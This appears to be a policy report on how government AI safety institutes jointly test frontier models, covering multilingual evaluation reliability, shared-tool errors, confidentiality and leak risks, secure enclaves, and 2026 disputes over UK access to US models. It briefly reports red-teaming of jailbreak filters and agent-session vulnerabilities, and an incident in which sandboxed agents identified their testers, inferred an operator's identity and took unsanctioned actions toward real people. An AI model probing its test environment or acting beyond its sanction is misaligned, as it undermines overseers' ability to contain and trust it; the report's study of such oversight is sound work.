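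The automatic scores were much less reliable in some languages than in others. The AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on at most 5% in four of the ten languages. In a breakdown that Japan's institute published for one benchmark, its reviewers found 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, and the judge had accepted 40 of them. For the other model, the judge had accepted 19 of the 30 unacceptable answers. A common reason for disagreement across the exercise was that a model gave a warning and then helped anyway.

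Translation caused other differences. For example, machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin and needed heavy editing. Even a good translation may test something different in another country. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poetry, which had already expired in Canada, so the Canadian institute considered the prompt invalid there. English and French human reviewers also reached opposite verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection, because they disagreed about how much detail would help someone do it.

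This exercise also included some plain duplication. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Chinese tests with slightly different technical set-ups, and the institutes made several trial runs in a few languages. The trial runs were consistent enough that the institutes analysed only one run per language.

AISI also ran hacking tasks on Mistral Large, including more than 130,000 attempts at prompts from a French benchmark. The institutes agreed on instructions and software before these tests, which saved them much of the reconciling they might otherwise have done afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The document also cautions against treating the results as a judgement of whether a model is safe to release.

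In July 2025 the Network turned to testing agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. In the part on data leakage and fraud, one AI judge disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time on average and another about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Translation was also harder than for chatbots, because the tools contain computer code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the agent could fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

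AISI, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the hacking tasks on two models, with ten attempts at each task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models solved 57% and 49% of the tasks in the Intercode benchmark on some attempts but not on others. If a model was about as likely to solve each of these tasks as to fail it, two institutes that ran the identical test with one attempt per task would get different results on roughly a quarter of all the tasks. Their average scores would be closer. In the actual tests, the uncertainty in the average scores fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

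The three institutes then varied the settings. More randomness in the output lowered the score of one of the two models. Scores barely changed when the institutes doubled the amount of text an agent could process and write, removed a tool or changed the instructions. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Both models did far worse on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, than on Intercode. This suggests that a second institute would learn more by using a different benchmark than by rerunning the same one with other settings, although the evidence comes from only two models.

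*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documented role of every member in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models, while Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of them. Canada translated and checked answers in Cantonese and Farsi. Kenya did the same in Swahili and wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing. Members like these added languages and tasks rather than repeating the leaders' work.

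The public documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. They may also leave out some of what the members did. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise that the Network had published.

### Shared tools, shared mistakes

The formula above assumes that testers miss flaws independently of each other. This assumption fails when testers use the same tools, because they will all miss any flaw that those tools can't reveal.

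Suppose, as an invented example, that all institutes use the same method, which cannot detect 30% of flaws, and that each institute finds half of all flaws. Two institutes would together find 64% of the flaws, compared with 75% if their results were independent. Five would find 70%, compared with 97%. Adding more institutes that use the same method could not raise the total above 70%.

Government testers share many of their tests and tools. In the agent exercise, the institutes used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built, although CAISI did not take part. They also used Inspect, testing software made by AISI.

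Repetition would not have revealed some of the problems in that exercise. Seah and colleagues searched the records of the Intercode tasks for signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, and found them in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The agents could still have solved the tasks in other ways, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. Another institute using the same files would probably have run into the same faults and got a similarly low score, so the two institutes would have agreed on a wrong result.

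Automatic scoring has the same weakness. In the part on leakage and fraud, both AI judges were more lenient than people in most languages. Korea tested additional models and settings but kept the same two judges so that its results could be compared with Singapore's. That made sense for the exercise, but it meant Korea's results could contain the same errors.

Institutes that use the same tools can compare results easily, and a developer has less to set up for each tester, but institutes are more likely to notice each other's mistakes if their tools differ. In the pilot, the institutes found the error in the maths scores because their programs differed, but they then had to spend time working out what the differences were.

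CAISI and AISI work together as well as sharing software. When the US institute signed its first agreements with developers in 2024, NIST said the institute would give them feedback in close collaboration with its British partner. In 2025, NIST described CAISI's work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems as "completed in partnership with" AISI. Because they collaborate this closely, the two institutes are not independent in the formula's sense.

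Institutes can also find more flaws if they talk to each other and divide the search. Suppose two institutes each have time to search half of a system thoroughly. At least one of them will find a given flaw 75% of the time if they choose their halves independently at random, and every time if they agree to take different halves.

### What CAISI and AISI found in the same systems

The clearest public case of the two institutes finding different problems is their testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what each institute did.

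CAISI looked for security weaknesses in the product. Early access helped its staff understand how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of an agent's session. CAISI thought the vulnerabilities were useless to attackers until its experts in conventional security and in AI combined their methods. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

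AISI spent several months looking for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed the product in response to some, and in other cases changed how it enforced its rules or trained its filters further. AISI then tested the safeguards again. By the end, getting past all of them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

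The institutes found different problems largely because they were looking for different ones. OpenAI therefore got a first look at two separate risks, with no second check of either. The case is good evidence that two institutes can be worth having, but it does not show that either would have missed what the other found. A single institute with enough staff and both kinds of expertise might have found all of the problems. CAISI's findings also came after the release, so they would not have prevented any harm in the first days.

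The two institutes' tests overlapped more at Anthropic. The company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both tested several versions of the same safeguard before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The safeguard is a set of filters that detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. The institutes found several types of weakness, one of which led Anthropic to redesign the safeguard instead of just fixing the fault.

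Anthropic credits these findings to "government red-teamers" without saying which institute found what, so the two institutes' findings could have been nearly identical or had nothing in common. Anthropic did give the testers its records of vulnerabilities it already knew about, which should reduce duplication.

If a developer published the overlap between two testers' findings, outsiders could estimate how many flaws were still undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose one institute finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second institute found half of the first one's flaws, so its 10 are probably about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20. Together the institutes found 16, so about 4 remain.

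Some duplication is necessary, because two institutes' lists of findings must overlap to give an estimate of what both missed. The estimate also depends on the institutes working independently. If they share tools, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

### When to repeat a test

The pilot is the best argument for repeating tests to catch errors. Three institutes ran a simple public test and initially got results more than five points apart because of details that none of them had thought worth aligning. Tests of dangerous capabilities are more complicated and leave more room for such mistakes, which might lead a developer to hold back a safe model or release a dangerous one.

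Repetition may also protect against pressure on the testers. A government that wants a domestic company to succeed might prefer a reassuring result, and an institute may hesitate to criticise a developer whose goodwill it needs for access to the next model. Leaving out a serious problem is harder when another institute is likely to find it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the general principle that oversight should have redundancy, diverse institutions and no single point of failure.

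Having a foreign institute repeat a test helps protect against pressure from the first institute's government, because the foreign institute is less exposed to that government. When testing is voluntary, a second tester adds little protection against pressure from the developer, because both institutes may rely on the same developer for access.

Redundancy can also leave gaps in monitoring. Rost describes this problem with the software that American courts use to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. There are many tools and many jurisdictions, so no single failure can affect the whole country, but nobody monitors all of them. Ten institutes would have the same problem if each assumed another was checking a particular risk.

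One argument against repeating tests is that evaluators are scarce, and two who run the same test have less time for other tests. OpenAI argues that the US federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, because no American state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. OpenAI has an interest in dealing with fewer testers, and it was writing about states, not foreign governments. Still, the Frontier Model Forum has also pointed to a shortage of qualified experts.

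The joint exercises give this view some support. The AI judges in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and no Indian institute took part to check the first two. Adan and colleagues note that the members best able to detect such errors had the least control over the scoring. An evaluator who speaks Swahili would probably contribute more by testing in that language than by confirming an English result.

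A government may also repeat a test so that its own staff can learn from it. UK AISI says its work with developers is meant to help them strengthen their systems and to give governments a better understanding of the risks. Staff at a young institute may learn a great deal from a test even when the developer learns nothing new. But they can learn much of this by testing models that are already public, as the Network's members did, without taking up a developer's time in the weeks before a release.

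The two views conflict less if institutes treat automated benchmarks and expert attacks differently. An automated benchmark tends to give similar average results each time, so a full rerun mainly catches mistakes in the set-up. It is most useful when the benchmark is new or the result is surprising. The results of expert attacks depend much more on who carries them out. A second team using its own methods may find flaws that the first team missed in the same safeguard, especially if they are hard to find.

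A reviewer can check a benchmark without running all of it again. In the agent exercise, 13% of one model's failed attempts showed signs of a fault in the test environment. By the formula above, a reviewer who read 20 of these failed attempts, chosen at random, would have had a 94% chance of seeing at least one affected attempt. Such a review would catch many ordinary errors, but it would not help if the test used the wrong questions. The reviewer would need the first institute's records but not access to the model.

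## What confidentiality risks grow as more governments gain access?

The records an institute needs to check another's work may contain the model's unfixed flaws, its hazardous answers and details the developer has shared with almost nobody. Each additional government that tests the model or reads these records could leak such information. The risk depends on how many governments have access, what information each one holds and how well each protects it.

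### What could leak, and who would be harmed

| Information | What could follow from a leak | Who would be harmed most |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Competitors copy the model, and anyone can run it without safeguards | Developer and public |
| Unreleased capabilities and launch dates | Competitors change their plans or release first | Developer |
| Safeguard designs | Attackers learn what the filters look for and how to avoid it | Public, then developer |
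| Testers' question sets | Developers train models on the questions, so later scores mean little | Tester, and anyone relying on its results |
| Findings about flaws and dangerous capabilities | Attackers use a flaw before the developer fixes it | Public, then developer |

A leak of the model's weights is the hardest to put right because the developer can't recall the copies, whereas it can change a filter or launch date that leaks. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that stolen weights could help a competing state catch up with the leading companies and help criminals or terrorists misuse the model.

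Testers have to keep their questions secret from the developer as well as from outsiders. If a model was trained on the questions, its score partly measures memory. The tester then has to write new questions and can't compare new models with old ones on the same test. Some questions are also hazardous, because a good question about a pathogen may show an attacker which step matters.

The harm from a leaked finding depends on how quickly the developer can fix the problem. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, so details stolen a week later would have been of little use. Other findings stay sensitive for longer. Thurnherr notes that test results can point malicious actors to research they would not have thought promising, and that the methods testers use to bring out a dangerous capability also work for attackers.

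### How exposure depends on the form of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access into three levels: black-box, grey-box and white-box.

With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers. The weights stay on the developer's machines, so the tester mainly learns what the model can do and that a release is coming. But the prompts pass through the developer's systems, and the tester has to rely on the developer's promise not to record them.

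Black-box access can also include a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. This adds little risk to the developer's trade secrets, but it makes the public less safe, because a dishonest evaluator or someone who steals an evaluator's password could use the model to help with a cyberattack. So the technical level of access is a poor guide to how much harm a breach could do.

Grey-box access also gives the tester some of the model's internal values, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and may let the tester train the model further. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester can use these probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design. Further training also leaves the tester with data and methods for getting past safeguards, which attackers could use if the tester stored them insecurely.

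White-box access lets a tester inspect and change everything inside the model. It gives the most accurate results but carries the greatest security risk, because a tester could use it to reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights. Developers can reduce this risk by providing the inspection tools through an interface that keeps the weights on their own servers.

If the developer puts a copy of the model on government machines, the tester can hide its questions from the developer completely, but the weights are only as safe as the government's security. If the testing happens at the developer's site, the weights stay there and the company can escort visitors and control their devices, but the evaluators have to run their questions on the company's computers, which can expose the questions to the company.

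Much of what testers learn comes from documents and conversations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, source code and logs. UK AISI has received non-public tools and details of safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic describes daily contact with CAISI and AISI during critical phases, with frequent technical discussions. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies could carry know-how from one to another without meaning to, and this risk applies to any government institute that tests the whole industry.

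AI agents can also learn about the institute testing them. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, had identified the institute by name despite initial countermeasures. The agent also inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a later case in which agents in a cyber test took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. AISI has since changed its security and says more work remains. The incident was a failure to contain agents rather than a leak of a developer's secrets, but it shows that even an experienced institute can lose control of a test.

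### The chance of a leak with 2, 5 and 10 testers

If each of n testers has a chance p of leaking something in a year, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for finding flaws. The table uses an invented p of 2%.

| Government testers | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance of a leak within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
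| 2 | 4% | 18% |
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 18% | 64% |

The sixth to tenth testers add almost 9 percentage points to the yearly chance of a leak. If each tester has a 50% chance of finding a given flaw, the same five testers add only 3 points to the chance that someone finds it. A leak and a missed flaw aren't equally bad, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but the benefit of each additional tester shrinks much faster than the risk it adds.

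Evaluators outside government could also leak confidential information. They made up seven of the nine outside evaluators that tested GPT-5. If each had a 2% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak among the seven would be 13%, even if no government had access.

Institutes are unlikely to be equally secure. Suppose nine of them each have a 0.5% yearly chance of a leak and the tenth has a 10% chance. The yearly chance of at least one leak is then 14%, and most of that risk comes from the tenth institute. If it met the others' standard, the chance would fall to 5%. A developer should therefore worry more about the least secure government than about the number of governments.

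Leaks are unlikely to be independent either. Suppose all ten institutes keep their records on the same cloud service, which has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, and that nothing can leak any other way. The yearly chance of a leak is then 2%, instead of the 18% that ten independent 2% risks would give, but a single break-in exposes all ten institutes. If they all hold the same model weights, this is an improvement, because one stolen copy does nearly all the damage. If each holds its own secret test questions, one break-in could ruin all ten sets of tests.

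A foreign intelligence service that wants a model can also choose its target. It will look for the institute with the weakest security, and if it fails there, it can try the next one. Sharing makes the choice easier because each institute then holds the others' findings as well as its own. If ten institutes each find one flaw and share it with all the others, there are 100 records to protect instead of ten.

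### Thurnherr's proposal for what to share

Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, proposes how the American and British institutes should decide what to share with the rest of the Network. For any information that would be useful to share, she asks whether it may be proprietary, and whether a leak could advance sensitive AI research or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it. If either is yes, they should withhold it from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they should judge the case individually.

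| Decision | Information | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from setting up an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | Helps other institutes at low risk |
| Decide case by case | Early research, risk forecasts, detailed test methods, and results shared after a model's release | Useful, but could help attackers or upset developers |
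| Withhold from the Network | Results and model access before release, weights and other proprietary information, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | A leak could help competitors, hostile states or thieves |

She gives three reasons for sharing. Institutes that agree on methods and standards place fewer conflicting demands on companies and give developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness also shows other governments that the two institutes take their responsibility seriously. Finally, the institutes have limited staff and can achieve more if others build on their work.

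Her case for withholding rests partly on the institutes' dependence on developers. A company that sees its secrets spread may share less with the institute next time, and an institute without legal powers can do little about it. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) similarly say in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that companies may be less willing to sign voluntary testing agreements if they know the results will be shared with others.

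Under this proposal, a test result moves from "withhold" to "case by case" on the day the model comes out. Withholding results until then protects the developer when a leak would harm it most, but does little for a government that wants to warn its hospitals and power companies before attackers get the model. Such a government would need a separate arrangement with the United States or Britain.

Thurnherr calls the proposal provisional and expects changes in the institutes' powers to affect it. The EU AI Office, for example, can now demand access, so it depends less on companies' goodwill, although the national security risks remain. She also assumes that Britain, like the United States, has better access than the Network's other members. Britain's advantage looks less secure since the reported US request to withhold new models from AISI.

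She acknowledges that her categories are broad. "Results" could mean a one-sentence finding that a model is no better than its predecessor at planning cyberattacks, which might be safe to share even before release. It could also mean a thousand pages of the model's attempts, which might still be dangerous to share a year later.

### Classified information, public records and trade secrets

Governments classify their most sensitive material, which limits access to people who have security clearance and need the material for their work. CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified environments. Another government would normally see the results of those tests only under an agreement on protecting classified information, and could not pass them on without American consent.

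Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest that it may be best for institutes to share methods for national security tests only where their governments already exchange intelligence. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States do so through the Five Eyes alliance, but the Network's other six original members don't belong to it. Classification can also keep findings from the developer. Engineers without clearance may have to fix a flaw from a partial description.

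Freedom-of-information laws can require governments to release companies' documents. A company's technical report becomes a government record once an institute holds it, and journalists, campaigners or competitors can then request it. The US law exempts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and properly classified material. The British law protects information given in confidence, but its separate exemption for commercial interests applies only if the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in releasing it. If ten governments hold the same report, a requester needs only one of them to release it.

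A trade secret generally keeps its legal protection only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer needs confidentiality terms with every government that sees the secret. Companies can also use trade-secret law to avoid scrutiny. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes trade-secret claims as a challenge for enforcing the EU AI Act.

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission, national market surveillance authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code, except in cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. *Recital 167*, which explains the aims of this duty, also mentions public and national security, legal proceedings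 and classified information.

This duty covers people who apply the AI Act, so it doesn't bind an institute in Washington or Nairobi that tests the same model under its own government's rules. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Arranging this among ten governments would take a lot of negotiation, and although a legal duty can deter leaks, it can't make leaked information confidential again.

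### Remedies and what they leave exposed

Developers and institutes could limit access according to need. Charnock and colleagues propose black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for models with much greater capabilities, and white-box access for the largest advances or when the decision to release depends on the tests. Adan, Guest and Araujo would instead divide countries into tiers. Core members of the Network would have strong cybersecurity and see everything the members share, while associate members would see a selection of it.

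Dividing countries this way reduces the number of places to protect, but it may exclude people whose skills the tests need. Kenya's institute can check Swahili answers that the automatic judges grade incorrectly. If it were an associate member without access to the most dangerous answers, the ones in Swahili might not be checked properly.

Common security standards would help most at the least secure institute, which accounts for most of the risk in the example above. Charnock and colleagues list measures from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's job requires, records of who opened which file, and supervised reading rooms. A developer could check every institute against the same list, though this would still take staff time. However, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical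 Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that a participant could hide a backdoor in infrastructure that countries build together.

Protecting an evaluator's questions can also make it harder to detect that someone has stolen the evaluator's account. Detailed logs help a developer notice the theft, but they can reveal the questions. The European Commission can require developers to switch off such logging.

Institutes could also share their conclusions without the questions and answers behind them. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model, it published a warning within a week that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Other governments could act on the warning without knowing how to repeat the attack. OpenAI once shared even less, telling METR only that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results,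 and METR had to trust that this was true.

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. AI testing methods are often harder to separate from dangerous knowledge, because designing a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon requires knowing how to build one.

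### Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose contents even the operator can't read. The developer loads its model into it, and the tester loads its questions. The enclave runs only a program that both have approved, and issues a certificate showing which program ran.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2024 trial by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes the software they used. Once everything was loaded, the test took less than two hours. Anthropic could read AISI's program but not, in principle, its biology questions. Neither side risked revealing a secret, however, because they used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and a public set of questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Falcon, Wagh and colleagues), the participants' own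 account, calls it a small-scale test.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot using real secrets on 27 August 2026. Google let outsiders test one of its Gemini models without seeing the weights, and Google could not see their questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute followed with its own unpublished questions. Google could not see the model's answers either.

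*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the set-up for AVERI's part. The questions came from a held-back set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's own cloud, with security features from Intel and Nvidia.

The pilot is good evidence that a government institute can test a company's model while both keep their secrets. But Flash-Lite is a small model that had been public since 2025, so the pilot doesn't show that the method works for the largest unreleased models. Beers and Toner expected scaling up to take significant engineering work but thought the basic research problems were solved. Charnock and colleagues are more cautious and say such tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale.

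Enclaves also don't remove every risk. An institute still has to trust the chip makers and, in this case, a cloud run by the company it was testing. A developer that can't see the questions can't tell if a dishonest tester is asking the model for help with a weapon. Once the results leave the enclave, they are as easy to leak as any others, and if ten institutes receive the same alarming result, it can leak from any of them.

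The United States is interested in the method too. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that meet the security needs of developers and data owners, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

### When secrecy protects a bad test

Secrecy can also hide mistakes. If the institutes in the Network's 2024 pilot had shared only their conclusions, Singapore's wrong maths score might have gone uncorrected. Charnock and colleagues make the same argument about developers' own tests. A company may report results only with safeguards switched on, which makes the model look less dangerous. Full records could also show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the test was poor.

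CEPA reports that governments around the world don't want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. A government that can't check whether a model is safe has to decide how far to trust whoever says it is. Beers and Toner argue that developers should have less room to refuse, because the new technology means privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer "conclusive excuses" for keeping researchers out. They want legislation as a backstop because the developer could reject any proposed test in the trials so far.

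The argument is stronger for tests that an enclave can run than for expert attacks that take months and depend on daily conversations with the developer's engineers. For these, someone outside the original team has to read the records, which may include working attacks and hazardous biological information.

Checking such records doesn't require showing them to everyone. In the invented example with a 2% yearly risk, letting one more institute read everything raises the chance of a leak from 2% to 4%, and letting nine more read it raises the chance to 18%. One competent reviewer would catch many of the errors that ten would. But if the reviewer is always the first institute's closest partner, other governments may not trust the result any more than before.

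Other governments could still judge some of an institute's work for themselves, because the institute can publish how long it had the model, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts it made at each task and how uncertain its scores are. None of this would help anyone build a weapon. A government that learned the testers had only four days and made one attempt per task would know to put little weight on a reassuring result.

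## Can the developer's home government decide who tests, and in what order?

A developer's home government can influence who tests a model, and in what order, as long as testing is voluntary. AISI sees unreleased models because developers agree to show them, and a developer can stop doing so if its home government asks. In September 2026 the US government reportedly made such a request, and AISI went without access to at least one important model. The United States dropped the request within weeks, after British lobbying that few other governments could match.

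### The export controls of June 2026

The US government had already restricted foreign access by legal order. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and Anthropic offers it only to selected organisations. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

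According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the order reportedly followed a US company's warning that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's view.

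The department relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows it to require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Britain is not one of those countries, but the order applied to every foreign person, so its wording covered AISI's evaluators. According to Mondaq, treating a model as a controlled item is novel, and so is treating access to one as an export.

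On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Fable 5 could return to general release, but Mythos 5 returned only to approved US organisations.

OpenAI accepted limits without an order. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cites an unnamed source who said the White House wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A competitor had lost its newest products overnight two weeks earlier, which gave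 OpenAI good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

It is still disputed how voluntary such cooperation is. An executive order of 2 June ruled out a licensing regime and promised a voluntary process in which developers share models with the government 30 days before a broader release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The White House finalised its testing framework in early August. It covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), and the details were not public at the time.

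Two unnamed sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A US official replied that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", as quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company may formally make the decision but be afraid to go against the government's wishes.

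### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, to US organisations only. AISI had not tested it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times reported that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to Bloomberg in NDTV Profit.

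AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. He also noted that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, Mint reports. Astra came out two days after Mythos 5.1, so AISI had not lost access to American models in general.

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US had reviewed them. Reuters describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. All three sources are anonymous, but they include officials from both governments,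 so the evidence that the request was made is fairly strong.

It is less certain that the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but the reports don't say when the White House made the request, and Anthropic declined to comment. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the senior official as calling a US review "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the US either finished reviewing Astra before AISI began or made an exception for it.

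Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. The dates make this plausible, but neither company has confirmed it.

### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its early access. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

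Access seems to have resumed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists AISI among three outside bodies that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. The evidence for OpenAI is slightly weaker. AISI published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, two weeks after the release. OpenAI said the institute had used a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, but AISI could have tested that version after the launch.

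| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US order restricts foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's public statement |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only | Anthropic's announcement |
| September | AISI has no access to Mythos 5.1 | De Zoete's letter |
| 24 September | Politico reports the US request | Two unnamed sources, then an unnamed British official |
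| 11–12 October | The US reverses its position | The Telegraph, then Narayan on the record |
| November | AISI tests the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release | Press account of Anthropic's release |

### The American, British and company positions

The US official argued that American systems should be secure before the government's partners get the model. AISI's later results support the worry behind this argument. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra breached the network in just over five hours, and that the test had taken five months to build. The network had no human defenders and the model's safeguards were off. Even so, a government might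 reasonably want its power companies to patch their software before anyone else has such a model.

This is a good reason to give the model to American defenders first, but a weaker reason to keep it from AISI, because a test in London doesn't stop anyone in the United States from patching. The security argument for delay therefore has to be that AISI might leak or misuse the model. The official's other reason, "because they're American companies", is about who is entitled to go first and would apply even to a harmless model.

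The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders". British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so a delay that protects American systems can leave British ones exposed for longer. AISI may also find flaws in the model that the American testers miss, which would benefit users in both countries.

The US review may also be less thorough than the British one. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence on the findings, while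 others expect the arrangement to bring the centre more attention and money. Other US bodies may also be involved in such reviews, but if CAISI does most of the work, foreign institutes, including the better-funded AISI, would be waiting for it.

The developers have said little. When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". Together with Altman's memo, this suggests that both companies would prefer wider access but don't want a public dispute with Washington. Both have a commercial interest in foreign customers. Neither has said whether it would refuse a similar request in future.

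### How a request creates a queue

Once a developer agrees to wait for a US review, AISI gets access after that review instead of during it. No law has to change, and AISI has no contractual claim to enforce.

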